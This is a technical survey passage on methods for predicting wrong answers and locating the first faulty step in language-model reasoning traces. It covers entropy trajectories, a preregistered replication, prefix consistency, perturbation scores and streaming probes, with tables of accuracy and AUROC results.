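Two checks suggest that the shape test does more than detect long traces or hard problems. Entropy has more chances to rise in a longer trace, but the association with correctness remained when Zhao controlled for the number of steps. He also grouped the pilot problems by how well three separately written traces agreed on the answer, as a rough measure of difficulty. In every group, traces with steadily falling entropy were between 18 and 24 points more accurate than the others.

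The shape test uses about 25 continuations per problem, or roughly 1,500 tokens. Zhao compared it with self-consistency, which samples several complete traces and takes the most common answer. When each method answered only the 73.7% of problems on which its confidence was highest, voting among three traces reached 70.6% accuracy and the shape test 68.8%. That difference is small for 221 problems, but voting also used fewer tokens, at 831 per problem.

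### More certain is not always more correct

In Zhao's pilot, answer entropy fell slightly more on average in wrong traces than in right ones (0.68 against 0.59 nats). He attributes this to traces that converge quickly on a wrong answer. Entropy cannot distinguish these from successful traces, because it measures how concentrated the answers are, regardless of which answer is most common.

Suppose four continuations give the right answer, 18, and one gives 12, and a step later all five give 12. The entropy falls from 0.50 to 0, so the step passes Zhao's test even though no continuation now gives the right answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, track the share of each answer to distinguish such cases. They call a failure an "escape" if the right answer was the most common at the start but not at the end, and "never discovered" if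 it was never the most common. Models with similar accuracy often differed in how they failed. Sorting failures this way requires knowing the right answer, but a monitor that already has the five answers can record when the most common one changes.

The link between falling entropy and progress towards the right answer also depends on the model's training. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) tested this in 16 models with 16 continuations per prefix. For each trace, they correlated answer entropy with the surprisal of the right answer. A positive correlation means the right answer tends to become more probable as entropy falls. On GSM8K, the average correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was −0.32 before it was tuned to follow instructions and 0.76 afterwards. Some models had a strong positive correlation without this tuning,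 including both sizes of Qwen 2.5 (0.68 and 0.78).

To directly test the effect of training, the same researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model on worked GSM8K solutions. Its correlation started below zero and became consistently positive. But training for reasoning did not guarantee a positive correlation on harder problems. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained on the larger model's reasoning traces) had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on algebra problems from MATH. The researchers think such reversals happen when problems are beyond a model's ability. Their 600-token limit may also have contributed, since this model often writes much more.

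### Cochran's replication

Cochran registered his hypotheses and criteria for success on a public registry in August 2026, before running the main experiments, so that he could not choose the criteria to fit the results. He used the complete test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH-500 (500 problems), and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the original Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and the same distilled DeepSeek model.

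The first three hypotheses were that traces in which entropy fell steadily would be more accurate, that the total fall would correlate with correctness at less than 0.10 in either direction, and that accuracy would drop as the number of rises grew. For the distilled model, Cochran registered a plan to estimate the accuracy gap without predicting its direction. The fifth hypothesis concerned a filter that combined the number of rises with the agreement among the last five answers.

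| Model and benchmark | Traces that fall steadily | Their accuracy advantage, in points (95% interval) | Correlation of total fall with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 56.3% | 9.6 (5.6 to 13.8) | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, MATH-500 | 14.6% | 27.5 (16.6 to 38.5) | 0.41 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 69.3% | 20.7 (15.0 to 26.7) | 0.03 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.5 (1.1 to 14.1) | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 51.1% | 21.9 (17.8 to 26.4) | 0.13 |
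| Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | 15.7% | 21.9 (9.2 to 33.0) | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek distilled, GSM8K | 1.3% | 48.9 (28.7 to 66.8) | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek distilled, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 10.0 (−26.1 to 78.0) | 0.38 |

Cochran replicated the shape result. The advantages for Qwen were 9.6 and 27.5 points, close to the 11.5 and 33.3 that Zhao found on the same full test sets. Cochran's procedure differed in several ways, including the temperature of the main trace (0.7) and the rule for cutting steps, so the result does not depend on one exact procedure.

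The number of rises predicted errors in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen on GSM8K, accuracy was 88.8% with no rises, 84.2% with one, 69.9% with two and 47.1% with three or more. Among traces with at least one rise, the size of the largest rise added little to the prediction, as Zhao had found.

The total fall in entropy, by contrast, was uninformative for Qwen on GSM8K, the only case that matches Zhao's pilot, but its correlation with correctness was 0.41 for the same model on MATH-500. Only two of the eight combinations met the registered criterion for a negligible correlation. Zhao had not published a figure for the other six, so these results limit his claim but don't contradict his data.

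One likely reason for the difference is that the total fall can be small both on easy problems and on problems that the model cannot solve. On an easy problem, the continuations may agree from the start, so the entropy begins and ends at 0, while on a problem that the model cannot solve, it may begin and end high. GSM8K probably has many more easy problems, which would cancel out the signal from the hard ones.

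The filter also met its criterion for Qwen. Its accepted answers had an error rate 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 15.5 points lower on MATH-500 than the same number of answers accepted by the shape test. This result is less secure than the others because the original analysis code had accepted too many answers, and Cochran chose how to correct it after noticing the problem.

### The last step against the whole sequence

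Cochran also compared the measures by AUROC, although he had not registered this analysis in advance.

| Model and benchmark | Steady fall, yes or no | Number of rises | Entropy at last step | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.486 |
| Qwen 2.5, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 | 0.738 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 | 0.517 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 | 0.668 |
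| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek distilled, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 | 0.779 |
| DeepSeek distilled, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.758 |

Entropy at the last step beat the yes-or-no test in all eight rows. The comparison puts the test at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it has only two values and so cannot rank traces within either group. The number of rises can take more than two values, and last-step entropy still beat it in seven rows. Zhao used another measure, based on the error rate among the answers a system keeps as it keeps more of them. On that measure, last-step entropy beat the yes-or-no test in six or seven rows, depending on a detail of the calculation that Zhao did not specify.

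If the last step carries most of the information, a system could sample five continuations at that step instead of about 25 across the trace. But it would have no warning until the reasoning was nearly finished.

Some of the advantage of last-step entropy came from how Cochran defined a correct answer. He scored the most common answer among the last five continuations, which also determine the last-step entropy, rather than the answer in the trace itself. If those five continuations all give different answers, the entropy is at its highest and the "most common" answer is chosen arbitrarily, so it is likely to be wrong even if the trace ended correctly.

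Cochran measured the effect by rerunning 100 MATH-500 problems with Qwen and keeping the full text. When he scored the trace's own answer instead, the AUROC of last-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the AUROC stayed at 0.660 for the number of rises and 0.541 for the yes-or-no test. Last-step entropy still scored higher than both, but by much less. The correlation for the total fall changed only from 0.35 to 0.32, so the shared samples do not explain most of that correlation.

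Cochran found the early part of the sequence less useful than Zhao had reported. In Zhao's pilot, checking only the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap with 60% of the compute. For Qwen, Cochran recovered 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. More traces pass when there are fewer changes to check, so these percentages are based on different groups of traces. Even so, much of the difference between right and wrong traces on hard problems appeared only later in the sequence.

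### How step boundaries change the result

Whether entropy falls at every step depends partly on where the program divides the trace. Suppose the entropies after four steps are 0.67, 0.95, 0.50 and 0. The trace fails the test because entropy rises after the second step. If the program treats the second and third steps as one, it doesn't sample between them, and the sequence becomes 0.67, 0.50, 0, which passes.

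Cochran told the models to put each step on its own line, but his program split the text only at blank lines. Qwen usually left blank lines between steps and Mistral often didn't, so Cochran excluded 14% of Mistral's GSM8K traces for having fewer than two usable entropies. In a sample of 100 traces that he examined in full, all 14 excluded traces would have had at least two steps if the program had split at every new line. The median number of steps would have risen from 2 to 8 for Mistral on GSM8K, and from 7 to 25 for Qwen on MATH-500.

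Mistral's remaining traces were also short, with a median of three entropies, which made the test easier to pass. So its high share of steadily falling traces (69.3% on GSM8K) is not directly comparable with Qwen's. Cochran had planned to repeat the analysis with other cutting rules but did not.

To limit the cost, he also divided each trace into at most eight steps, putting any remaining text into the last one. About half of Qwen's MATH-500 traces reached this limit. In those traces, the last step could contain much of the reasoning, and he did not measure any rises in entropy within it.

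### Traces cut off before the answer

Cochran's limit of 600 tokens cut off 36% of Qwen's MATH-500 traces. When he repeated the measurement with Zhao's limit of 512 tokens, that limit cut off 45%. Zhao did not report how many of his traces were cut off, and nobody can determine the number without his code or outputs.

Truncation could create a false link between the total fall and correctness. If the token limit cuts off a long trace on a hard problem before the continuations agree, the trace's last entropy stays high, its total fall is small and its answer is probably wrong. To test this, Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, which reduced the share of unfinished traces to 3.2%. The correlation became slightly stronger, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.57, so truncation is unlikely to be its main cause.

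Another difference between finished and unfinished traces remains untested. When a trace has already stated its answer, continuing it usually adds nothing, so the program has no answer to read and uses the previous step instead. In the 100 MATH-500 traces that Cochran kept in full, this happened in 65 of the 67 finished traces and none of the 33 unfinished ones. The "last" entropy for finished traces therefore usually comes from before the answer was stated, while for unfinished traces it comes from the point of interruption.

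### The distilled reasoning model

Answer entropy fell steadily in only 17 of the distilled DeepSeek model's 1,319 GSM8K traces and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 traces, so the model's accuracy advantages in the table mean little. A monitor that flagged every trace with a rise in entropy would flag about 99% of all traces. The number of rises still predicted errors, but weakly (0.562 and 0.599).

Sampling noise may explain much of this collapse. Suppose every continuation has an 80% chance of answering 18 and a 20% chance of answering 12, and these chances never change during the trace. Five samples could still split five to none, four to one or three to two, so the measured entropy would vary, rising from one step to the next about 33% of the time. The chance that it never rises is 38% in a trace with three measurements, but only 0.4% in one with nine. Real traces usually become more certain as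 they go on, which makes rises less common, but the distilled model's traces typically had eight or nine measurements, which gave noise many chances to cause a rise.

Zhao got identical results with every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats, but the small number of samples also makes this check less informative than it seems. Five answers can divide in only seven ways, and the entropies of any two of these differ by more than 0.10 nats. Smaller differences arise only when the program fails to read some of the answers, and Cochran found that just 1.9% of all rises were 0.10 nats or less. Changing the number of continuations is a better check, and Zhao found similar accuracy gaps with three, five and ten.

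The distilled model was also the most affected by the token limit. In a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, 58% of its traces were unfinished at 600 tokens and 22% at 4,096. Its 34% accuracy on GSM8K mostly reflects this limit. The high AUROC of its last-step entropy might also reflect it, since the continuations of an interrupted trace have only 150 more tokens to reach an answer. It is the only model in the study that writes the long reasoning typical of current systems, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work on those systems.

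### Regenerating only the ending

Prefix consistency uses the same idea with a single comparison. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) let a model finish its trace. Then they remove the last quarter and have the model write the ending again. If the new ending reaches the same answer, they treat the trace as more reliable. The method doesn't require token probabilities or a rule for dividing the trace into steps.

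The researchers tested five reasoning models on difficult mathematics and science problems. On science olympiad questions, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B repeated its answer 66% of the time when the answer was right and 22% of the time when it was wrong. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20, ahead of several confidence scores including Self-Certainty and DeepConf. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across all 20.

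Iwase and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same question, so these scores are not directly comparable with Cochran's. Neither Zhao nor Cochran did this, so there is better evidence that prefix consistency measures more than the question's difficulty.

Iwase and colleagues used the signal to weight votes among many traces. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and right and wrong answers recur at the rates above. Given enough traces, majority voting finds the right answer only if more than half of them reach it. With weighted voting, just over a quarter is enough, because 0.223 / (0.660 + 0.223) = 0.25. In the experiments, weighted voting matched the best accuracy of majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those used for regeneration.

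The method works poorly when wrong answers are also stable. On the science questions, a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model repeated 45% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones, which gave an AUROC of only 0.537. The method also needs a visible trace that the model can continue, which many commercial systems do not provide. Because it starts from a finished trace, it can help choose between answers but cannot stop a mistake while the model is still writing.

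## Finding the first wrong step

A score that predicts a wrong answer can still point to the wrong step in the trace. In studies that label the first wrong step, token entropy finds it only somewhat more often than chance. Methods designed for the task do better, but even the best miss it in 40% to 50% of faulty traces when they flag a fifth of the steps.

### How experts label the earliest error

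*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, each labeled with its first wrong step, if any, and several later studies use them. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models wrote the solutions. Because models break their text into paragraphs inconsistently, the researchers first had a language model divide each solution into logically complete steps without changing the wording.

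Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise then looked for the earliest error in each solution, using a reference solution. A step counts as wrong if it contains a faulty calculation, deduction or concept, or if it leaves out a necessary condition or justification. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined. The researchers kept a label only when three annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30% of the solutions.

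Steps after the first error get no label, because it is debatable whether valid deductions from a wrong premise count as correct.

The researchers sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer, 259 (51.8%) contained a faulty step. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench, 18.8% on MATH and 3.5% on GSM8K. Some of these faults may be missing justifications rather than false statements, and discarding some solutions may have shifted the figures. Still, on hard problems, a study that checks only final answers would count many correct alarms as false ones.

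The labels are also less certain on hard problems. The first three annotators chose the same step in only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions labelled as faulty, compared with 80.1% agreement on those labelled as error-free.

### Whether entropy rises at the mistake

On average, entropy rises at the mistake. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on competition mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each segment of the reasoning traces as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. Mean entropy jumped at the first invalid segment compared with surrounding segments. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports higher entropy at key error positions in four small models. *ExpSeek* (2026) also found higher entropy at web agents' wrong steps, but calls entropy a "noisy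 but valid signal" for steps before the answer.

The scores of right and wrong steps can differ on average and still overlap too much for a monitor to pick out the wrong step. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, tested this on about 2,500 ProcessBench solutions. They measured how much mean entropy changed from each step to the next, and removed everything after the first error so that later steps could not affect the result. Across five models, the AUROC for telling first wrong steps from correct ones was between 0.489 and 0.531, which is essentially guessing. Average entropy over the whole trace did differ between correct and incorrect traces, and correct traces ended with lower entropy.

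This result applies only to the change in entropy, and the level of entropy might work better. Also, the five models calculated probabilities for solutions that other models wrote, so their entropy may not match that of a model making its own mistake.

Position in the trace may explain some of the difference Zhu and colleagues found between valid and invalid segments. More than 85% of the first errors came in the first 30% of the trace, and entropy often falls as a trace goes on, with or without a mistake. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined individual traces for steps whose entropy was more than two standard deviations above the average. These peaks alone were not enough to tell right traces from wrong ones.

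### Why uncertainty and error come apart

Suppose a model gets this question: "Sam runs 4 km every day for a fortnight, then another 6 km. How far does Sam run in total?" The right answer is 62 km, but the model answers 66 km. The entropies below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Highest token entropy (nats) | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| "Start with the daily runs." | 0.69 | Yes |
| "A fortnight is 15 days." | 0.10 | No, it is 14 days |
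| "15 × 4 = 60 km." | 0.01 | Valid, given 15 days |
| "60 + 6 = 66 km." | 0.01 | Valid, given 60 km |

A monitor that flags the highest entropy would choose the opening line, which is correct. Entropy is high there because the model was equally likely to start with the daily runs or with the extra 6 km, and both lead to the same total.

Research on forking tokens helps separate this harmless uncertainty from uncertainty that can change the answer. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the term for tokens where the reasoning can branch into different outcomes. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. Llama began its conclusion with "At" (probability 0.252), but could also have used "After" (0.222) or "Now" (0.173). All three led to the same answer, so this was not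 a fork. Earlier, the model had written that Claire "is now left midfielder", where "left" had a probability of 0.773 and "right" had 0.222. Those two words led to different answers, and "right" was correct.

Surprisal ranks these two tokens in the wrong order, with 1.38 nats for "At" and 0.26 for "left". Finding forks directly means regenerating the text many times from each token, which Wen and colleagues think takes too much compute. A fork also shows only that the choice matters, not that the model chose wrongly.

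In the running example, the mistake is the claim that a fortnight is 15 days. The model gives "15" a probability of 0.98, so the entropy at that token is low. Token probabilities give almost no sign of an error that the model makes with near certainty.

The last two lines have the lowest entropy because they are simple, correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Zhu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real traces, where the model often continued with coherent reasoning from its wrong premise. But entropy stayed somewhat higher in later invalid segments than in valid ones, so the model was not always fully confident. When later steps do have low entropy, a monitor that misses the mistake as it happens may not catch it afterward.

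### Perturbing the input

Wen and colleagues tried to separate uncertainty about reasoning from uncertainty about wording without regenerating any text. They make tiny changes to the model's input and measure which tokens become more or less likely. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a little random noise to the embeddings of every token in the question and response, then recalculate the probability of each token that the model wrote. They repeat this 20 times, and a token's score is the variance of its log-probability:

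score = Var[ln p(token | noisy earlier tokens)]

For very small noise, this is approximately σ²‖g‖², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise (0.001) and g is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the earlier embeddings. The score is therefore high when a token depends strongly on the exact content of the earlier text, as the result of a deduction often does.

In the football puzzle, one noisy version of the input lowered the probability of "At" from 0.252 to 0.248 and that of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. The log-probability fell by 0.016 for "At" and by 0.105 for "left", so ranking the words by the size of the drop correctly identifies "left" as more suspect.

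An adversarial version replaces the random noise with a small shift that lowers the probability of the whole response. Each token's score is how much its log-probability falls. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, which added 0.28 seconds to a response that took 12.79 seconds to generate. The researchers applied both versions to finished responses. Both need access to the model's embeddings, and the adversarial one also needs its gradients.

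Neither version solves the problem of confident errors. If only two tokens are plausible, a small shift in the model's preference between them changes the chosen token's log-probability by (1 − p) times the shift, where p is that token's probability. The same shift would move the log-probability of a token with a probability of 0.99 less than a twentieth as far as that of a token with a probability of 0.77. In one failure that Wen and colleagues describe, a Qwen model reasoned from the premise that a tractor was the second oldest vehicle to the conclusion that it was the second newest. Harmless words such as "ranking" scored higher than the mistake.

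### How often perturbation finds the error

Wen and colleagues treated each sentence as one step and gave it the score of its highest-scoring token. They then checked whether the first wrong step was among the 10% or 20% of steps with the highest scores. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they used 300 faulty responses to MATH problems and 300 to logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 labelled the first wrong step in each response, and a human check of 180 labels confirmed 93.9% of them.

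The table shows the percentage of responses in which each method found the first wrong step, for the top 10% and the top 20% of steps. The first three rows also use the highest token score in each step.

| Method | Maths, Llama | Maths, Qwen | Maths, Mistral | Logic, Llama | Logic, Qwen | Logic, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 20 / 34 | 23 / 41 | 14 / 24 | 18 / 39 | 25 / 50 | 13 / 30 |
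| Surprisal | 19 / 30 | 21 / 38 | 16 / 28 | 21 / 41 | 27 / 50 | 15 / 32 |
| TokUR (noise in the weights) | 27 / 48 | 26 / 45 | 28 / 44 | 27 / 42 | 29 / 47 | 25 / 45 |
| CCP (ignores synonyms) | 20 / 35 | 31 / 50 | 21 / 34 | 27 / 44 | 30 / 54 | 20 / 40 |
| Graph Uncertainty (sampling) | 21 / 28 | 20 / 32 | 15 / 21 | 23 / 38 | 31 / 44 | 16 / 30 |
| Random perturbation | 40 / 54 | 33 / 50 | 31 / 50 | 33 / 50 | 38 / 55 | 28 / 46 |
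| Adversarial perturbation | 45 / 59 | 35 / 52 | 34 / 50 | 42 / 58 | 40 / 57 | 35 / 50 |

Flagging 10% or 20% of steps at random would find the error about that often. The chance is higher for short responses because every method flags at least one step, which is 17% of a six-step response.

Adversarial perturbation had the highest or joint highest score in every column. In the top 10% of steps, it found 12 to 25 percentage points more of the errors than entropy did. CCP, which discounts alternatives with the same meaning, also beat entropy in most columns. This suggests that entropy does worse partly because it includes uncertainty about wording.

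Entropy was worse at finding errors when averaged over a sentence. In Mistral's mathematical reasoning, mean entropy found 10% and 19% of the errors, about as many as random flagging would find. For predicting wrong responses, however, Ding and colleagues found that the mean worked better than the maximum.

Graph Uncertainty samples several responses and checks whether each sentence recurs in them. It did poorly at finding where an error began because sentences that build on a mistake also fail to recur. But it was the best method on a separate test of factual errors in biographies, with AUROCs between 0.778 and 0.887, compared with 0.576 to 0.678 for the two perturbation methods. The researchers suggest that invented facts often depend little on the earlier text, so changing that text slightly may not reveal them.

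Perturbation had a smaller advantage on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Wen and colleagues tested newer models on 100 faulty responses each. With gpt-oss-20b, adversarial perturbation ranked 32% of the errors in the top 10% of steps, compared with 18% for entropy. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the figures were 36% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance.

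Even at the best hit rate in the table, the monitor would raise many false alarms. If each response has 20 steps, flagging the top 10% means flagging two steps per response, or 200 steps across 100 faulty responses. Of these, 45 would be the first wrong step, a precision of 22.5%. The test left out responses without errors, but a monitor in use would flag steps in those too. Wen and colleagues suggest first using another method to find unreliable responses, and warn that perturbation scores may not be comparable between responses.

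Some flags on correct steps may still be informative, because the model got those steps right partly by luck. The researchers took error-free responses to questions the model often answered inconsistently, and regenerated each flagged step ten times from the same preceding text. For Llama on mathematics, the riskiest step in the top 10% went wrong in an average of 31% of regenerations when adversarial perturbation chose the steps, and in 23% when entropy did.

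### Comparing solutions when probabilities are hidden

Many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, use only the text. They sample 20 solutions to each question, keep those that reach the right answer, and compare each step of a trace with the steps in these correct solutions:

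step confidence = average over correct solutions of the step's best match in each solution

In the running example, "A fortnight is 15 days" would get a low score if the correct solutions all used 14 days, even if the model was confident when it wrote 15. "Start with the daily runs" would score well if enough correct solutions took that route. The method can therefore catch confident errors without penalizing harmless variation, but only on questions the model can sometimes answer correctly.

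This basic version needs the right answer, so it is better suited to diagnosing failures than to live monitoring. A second version, GIBS, represents each trace as a graph of intermediate results and the operations connecting them. It learns to predict which steps belong to the structure that correct solutions share, and can then score a new trace without the right answer.

Liu and colleagues tested how well each method separated first errors from correct steps on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o labeled the steps.

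| Model | GIBS (AUROC) | Token entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.616 | 0.557 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (32B) | 0.789 | 0.600 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.684 | 0.684 |

GIBS was clearly better than entropy for DeepSeek but tied with it for Phi-4. When the researchers counted every wrong step instead of only the first, entropy's AUROC for Phi-4 fell to 0.601. The drop fits the idea that models are often confident in steps that follow from a mistake, although the other two models showed little change.

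A human reader checked 50 failed traces per model. The step with the lowest GIBS score was the one the reader identified as wrong in 80% of DeepSeek's traces and 60% of Phi-4's. Across all models and datasets, 78% to 85% of the steps in the lowest-scoring fifth were wrong. That share is high partly because errors were so common. For Llama on GSM8K, the reported figures imply that nearly half of all steps were wrong.

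The researchers also tried using the majority answer in place of the known right answer. The AUROC on MoreHopQA barely changed for Phi-4 but fell from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama, whose majority answers were much less reliable. The majority answer is therefore least useful as a reference for models whose majority answer is often wrong.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

The first step that looks wrong may not be the step that introduced the error. If Sam's trace later mentioned "two weeks of 7 days each", a checker might notice the conflict there and blame that line, even though the mistake was the earlier claim of 15 days.

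In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present PRO, a system for finding the first wrong step. It uses language models to judge the text and does not measure uncertainty. PRO checks whether each step follows from the earlier text and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step, then re-examines places where the two results conflict. It lists the most likely sources of the error, tries rewriting each one, and uses the results to help choose among them.

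The researchers prove that no rule based only on the first check can always find the earliest point where either check fails. This limit matters in practice because real checkers accept plausible mistakes, whereas a perfect checker would reject an invalid step as soon as it appeared. A monitor that has only the steps so far must wait for at least one more before it can apply the second check.

On 400 GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, PRO found the first error in 68% to 81% of faulty traces, depending on the checking model. This was at most 6 points better than GoV, which only checks forward through the trace. PRO gained 8 to 15 points on medical traces with inserted errors, but it also rejected more of the sound traces with every model. On structured sums, it was slightly worse than GoV for the shortest problems (98.4% against 99.4%) and better for the longest (56.5% against 46.6%). Looking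 ahead seems to help most when an error has already affected later steps.

Uncertainty can also help decide where such a checker should look. *MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way when repairing failed medical reasoning to create training data. The method finds the step where entropy is high and has risen most compared with the previous three steps, then suggests that step and its neighbours to a stronger model. The stronger model reads the whole trace and decides where the first important error is, so entropy does not have to identify the exact step.

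### Exact labels at every position

Weak results on single steps could be due to bad labels, since people and grading models both make mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem with SALT, a benchmark of long tasks that each have exactly one right output. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code and translating DNA sequences by a fixed rule. A program generates each task and its reference text, then checks whether each unit of the model's output, such as one number in a matrix, exactly matches the reference.

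The researchers tested more than 50 models. When they compared right and wrong units within the same response, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7. Imperfect labels cannot explain this weak ranking. When they pooled units across responses, confidence scores ranked whole lines, such as matrix rows, significantly better than single units. A monitor may therefore be better at finding the region of an error than its exact position.

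SALT scores only the final answer, so it is indirect evidence about reasoning traces. It also compares units by position, so if a model leaves out one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the following letters can count as wrong even if the model translated each correctly. The model's confidence in those letters would then look misplaced, although its only mistake was the omission.

Amit and colleagues also tested whether errors cause more errors. They edited the earlier part of a model's DNA translation and had the model write the next letter again. Each letter depends only on the matching letter in the question, so mistakes in the earlier output should not matter. Yet adding mistakes made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting existing ones helped, but less. Steps after a first error may therefore contain new mistakes as well as valid deductions from a wrong premise.

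The researchers compared pairs of models that differed only in reasoning training, or only in whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning greatly increased the share of correct units but made the ranking of errors worse, reducing AUROC by 23.3% on average, with the largest drops in models trained to reason.

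## Judging reasoning that is not yet finished

A monitor can't identify the most suspect 10% of a response's steps until the response is finished, because a later step may look worse than any so far. Scores based only on the steps already written can still help predict a wrong answer, but in several studies they do so mainly near the end of the trace. A monitor that checks every step also raises far more false alarms than one would expect from its error rate per step.

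### How later text leaks into a score

*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) defines a prefix-safe score as one that depends only on the text so far and on settings fixed before the test. Researchers working with recorded traces can easily break this rule by accident because the later text is already in the file.

A program might flag any step whose entropy is far above the average for its trace. A step with an entropy of 0.5 nats stands out if the trace averages 0.2 but looks normal if it averages 0.6. The program cannot compute that average yet because it depends on steps the model has not written. Smoothing has the same problem because it uses later steps to revise earlier estimates, such as using step 10 to revise the estimate for step 3. Song and colleagues use smoothing only to find out how much information the later text holds.

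A result for "halfway through the trace" depends on the trace's final length, which isn't available to a live monitor. Reporting results at a fixed position avoids this problem. Grünefeld and colleagues, for example, reported an AUROC of 0.801 at the 300th token.

Information can also leak through the questions. If a study has four traces per question and trains a classifier on three of them, the classifier may learn that the question is hard and give the fourth a low score for that reason. Song and colleagues therefore put all the traces for a question in the same set, either training or test.

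### A bad step and a bad prefix

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate two probabilities after every sentence. The step score is the probability that the sentence introduced something false or unsupported, and the prefix score is the probability that the reasoning so far rests on such an error. A valid deduction from a wrong premise should have a low step score and a high prefix score. If the model later corrects the premise, the reasoning so far counts as sound again.

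The researchers collected 2,500 to 2,900 usable traces from each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 labelled each sentence for both targets. Both scores come from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token.

The step probe uses a weighted average of the activations within the current sentence, in which the last token counts 2.7 times as much as the first. New text would have little effect on an average over the whole prefix, since a 20-token sentence that follows 980 other tokens makes up 2% of that average. The step probe's AUROC was 0.878 for Llama, 0.867 for Qwen and 0.933 for a distilled DeepSeek model, compared with 0.823, 0.810 and 0.904 for a probe on the whole-prefix average. For Llama, a probe that used only 32 statistics of the sentence's token probabilities scored 0.747, so the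 activations held information that those probabilities did not.

The prefix probe takes the same input plus the step score. Its training penalises disagreement with the prefix labels, most heavily at the last sentence. It also adds a penalty when the step score s is higher than the prefix score q:

penalty = max(0, s − q)² · s²

With s = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the penalty is 0.29, which raises the prefix score. With s = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the penalty is zero.

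Across all sentences, the prefix probe had AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.880. Some of this performance may come from sentence position, because bad prefixes cluster late in a trace. At the last sentence, where each trace counts once, the AUROCs were 0.727 for Llama, 0.811 for Qwen and 0.922 for DeepSeek. The final verdicts on Llama's traces were right 78% of the time, but about 73% of Llama's answers were wrong, so a monitor that rejected every answer would have been right nearly as often.

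Early mistakes were the hardest to catch. With a fixed threshold, the step probe found about a third of the bad sentences in the first third of Llama's trace and more than 80% of those in the last third.

### What happens after a correction

In one example from Lu and colleagues, a model was asked when the person who wrote "I think, therefore I am" lived. The model identified Descartes, then began a confused and partly invented discussion of his birthplace. The prefix score rose from 0.22 to 0.46 at the first bad sentence, then to 0.77 at the next and eventually to 0.88. The model then returned to the question and gave the right dates. The score fell only from 0.87 to 0.71 over eight sound sentences in a row. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the monitor would still have been rejecting the trace when the model reached the correct answer.

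Lu and colleagues conclude that the bad state builds up quickly and fades slowly. Their training method may partly explain this, because the extra penalty raises the prefix score after a bad sentence but never lowers it after a good one.

The labels also rely on hindsight, because Claude had access to whether the final answer was right when it labelled the sentences. The researchers then discarded any trace whose last prefix label disagreed with that verdict. The probe's input includes only the reasoning so far, but its target can depend on what the model wrote later.

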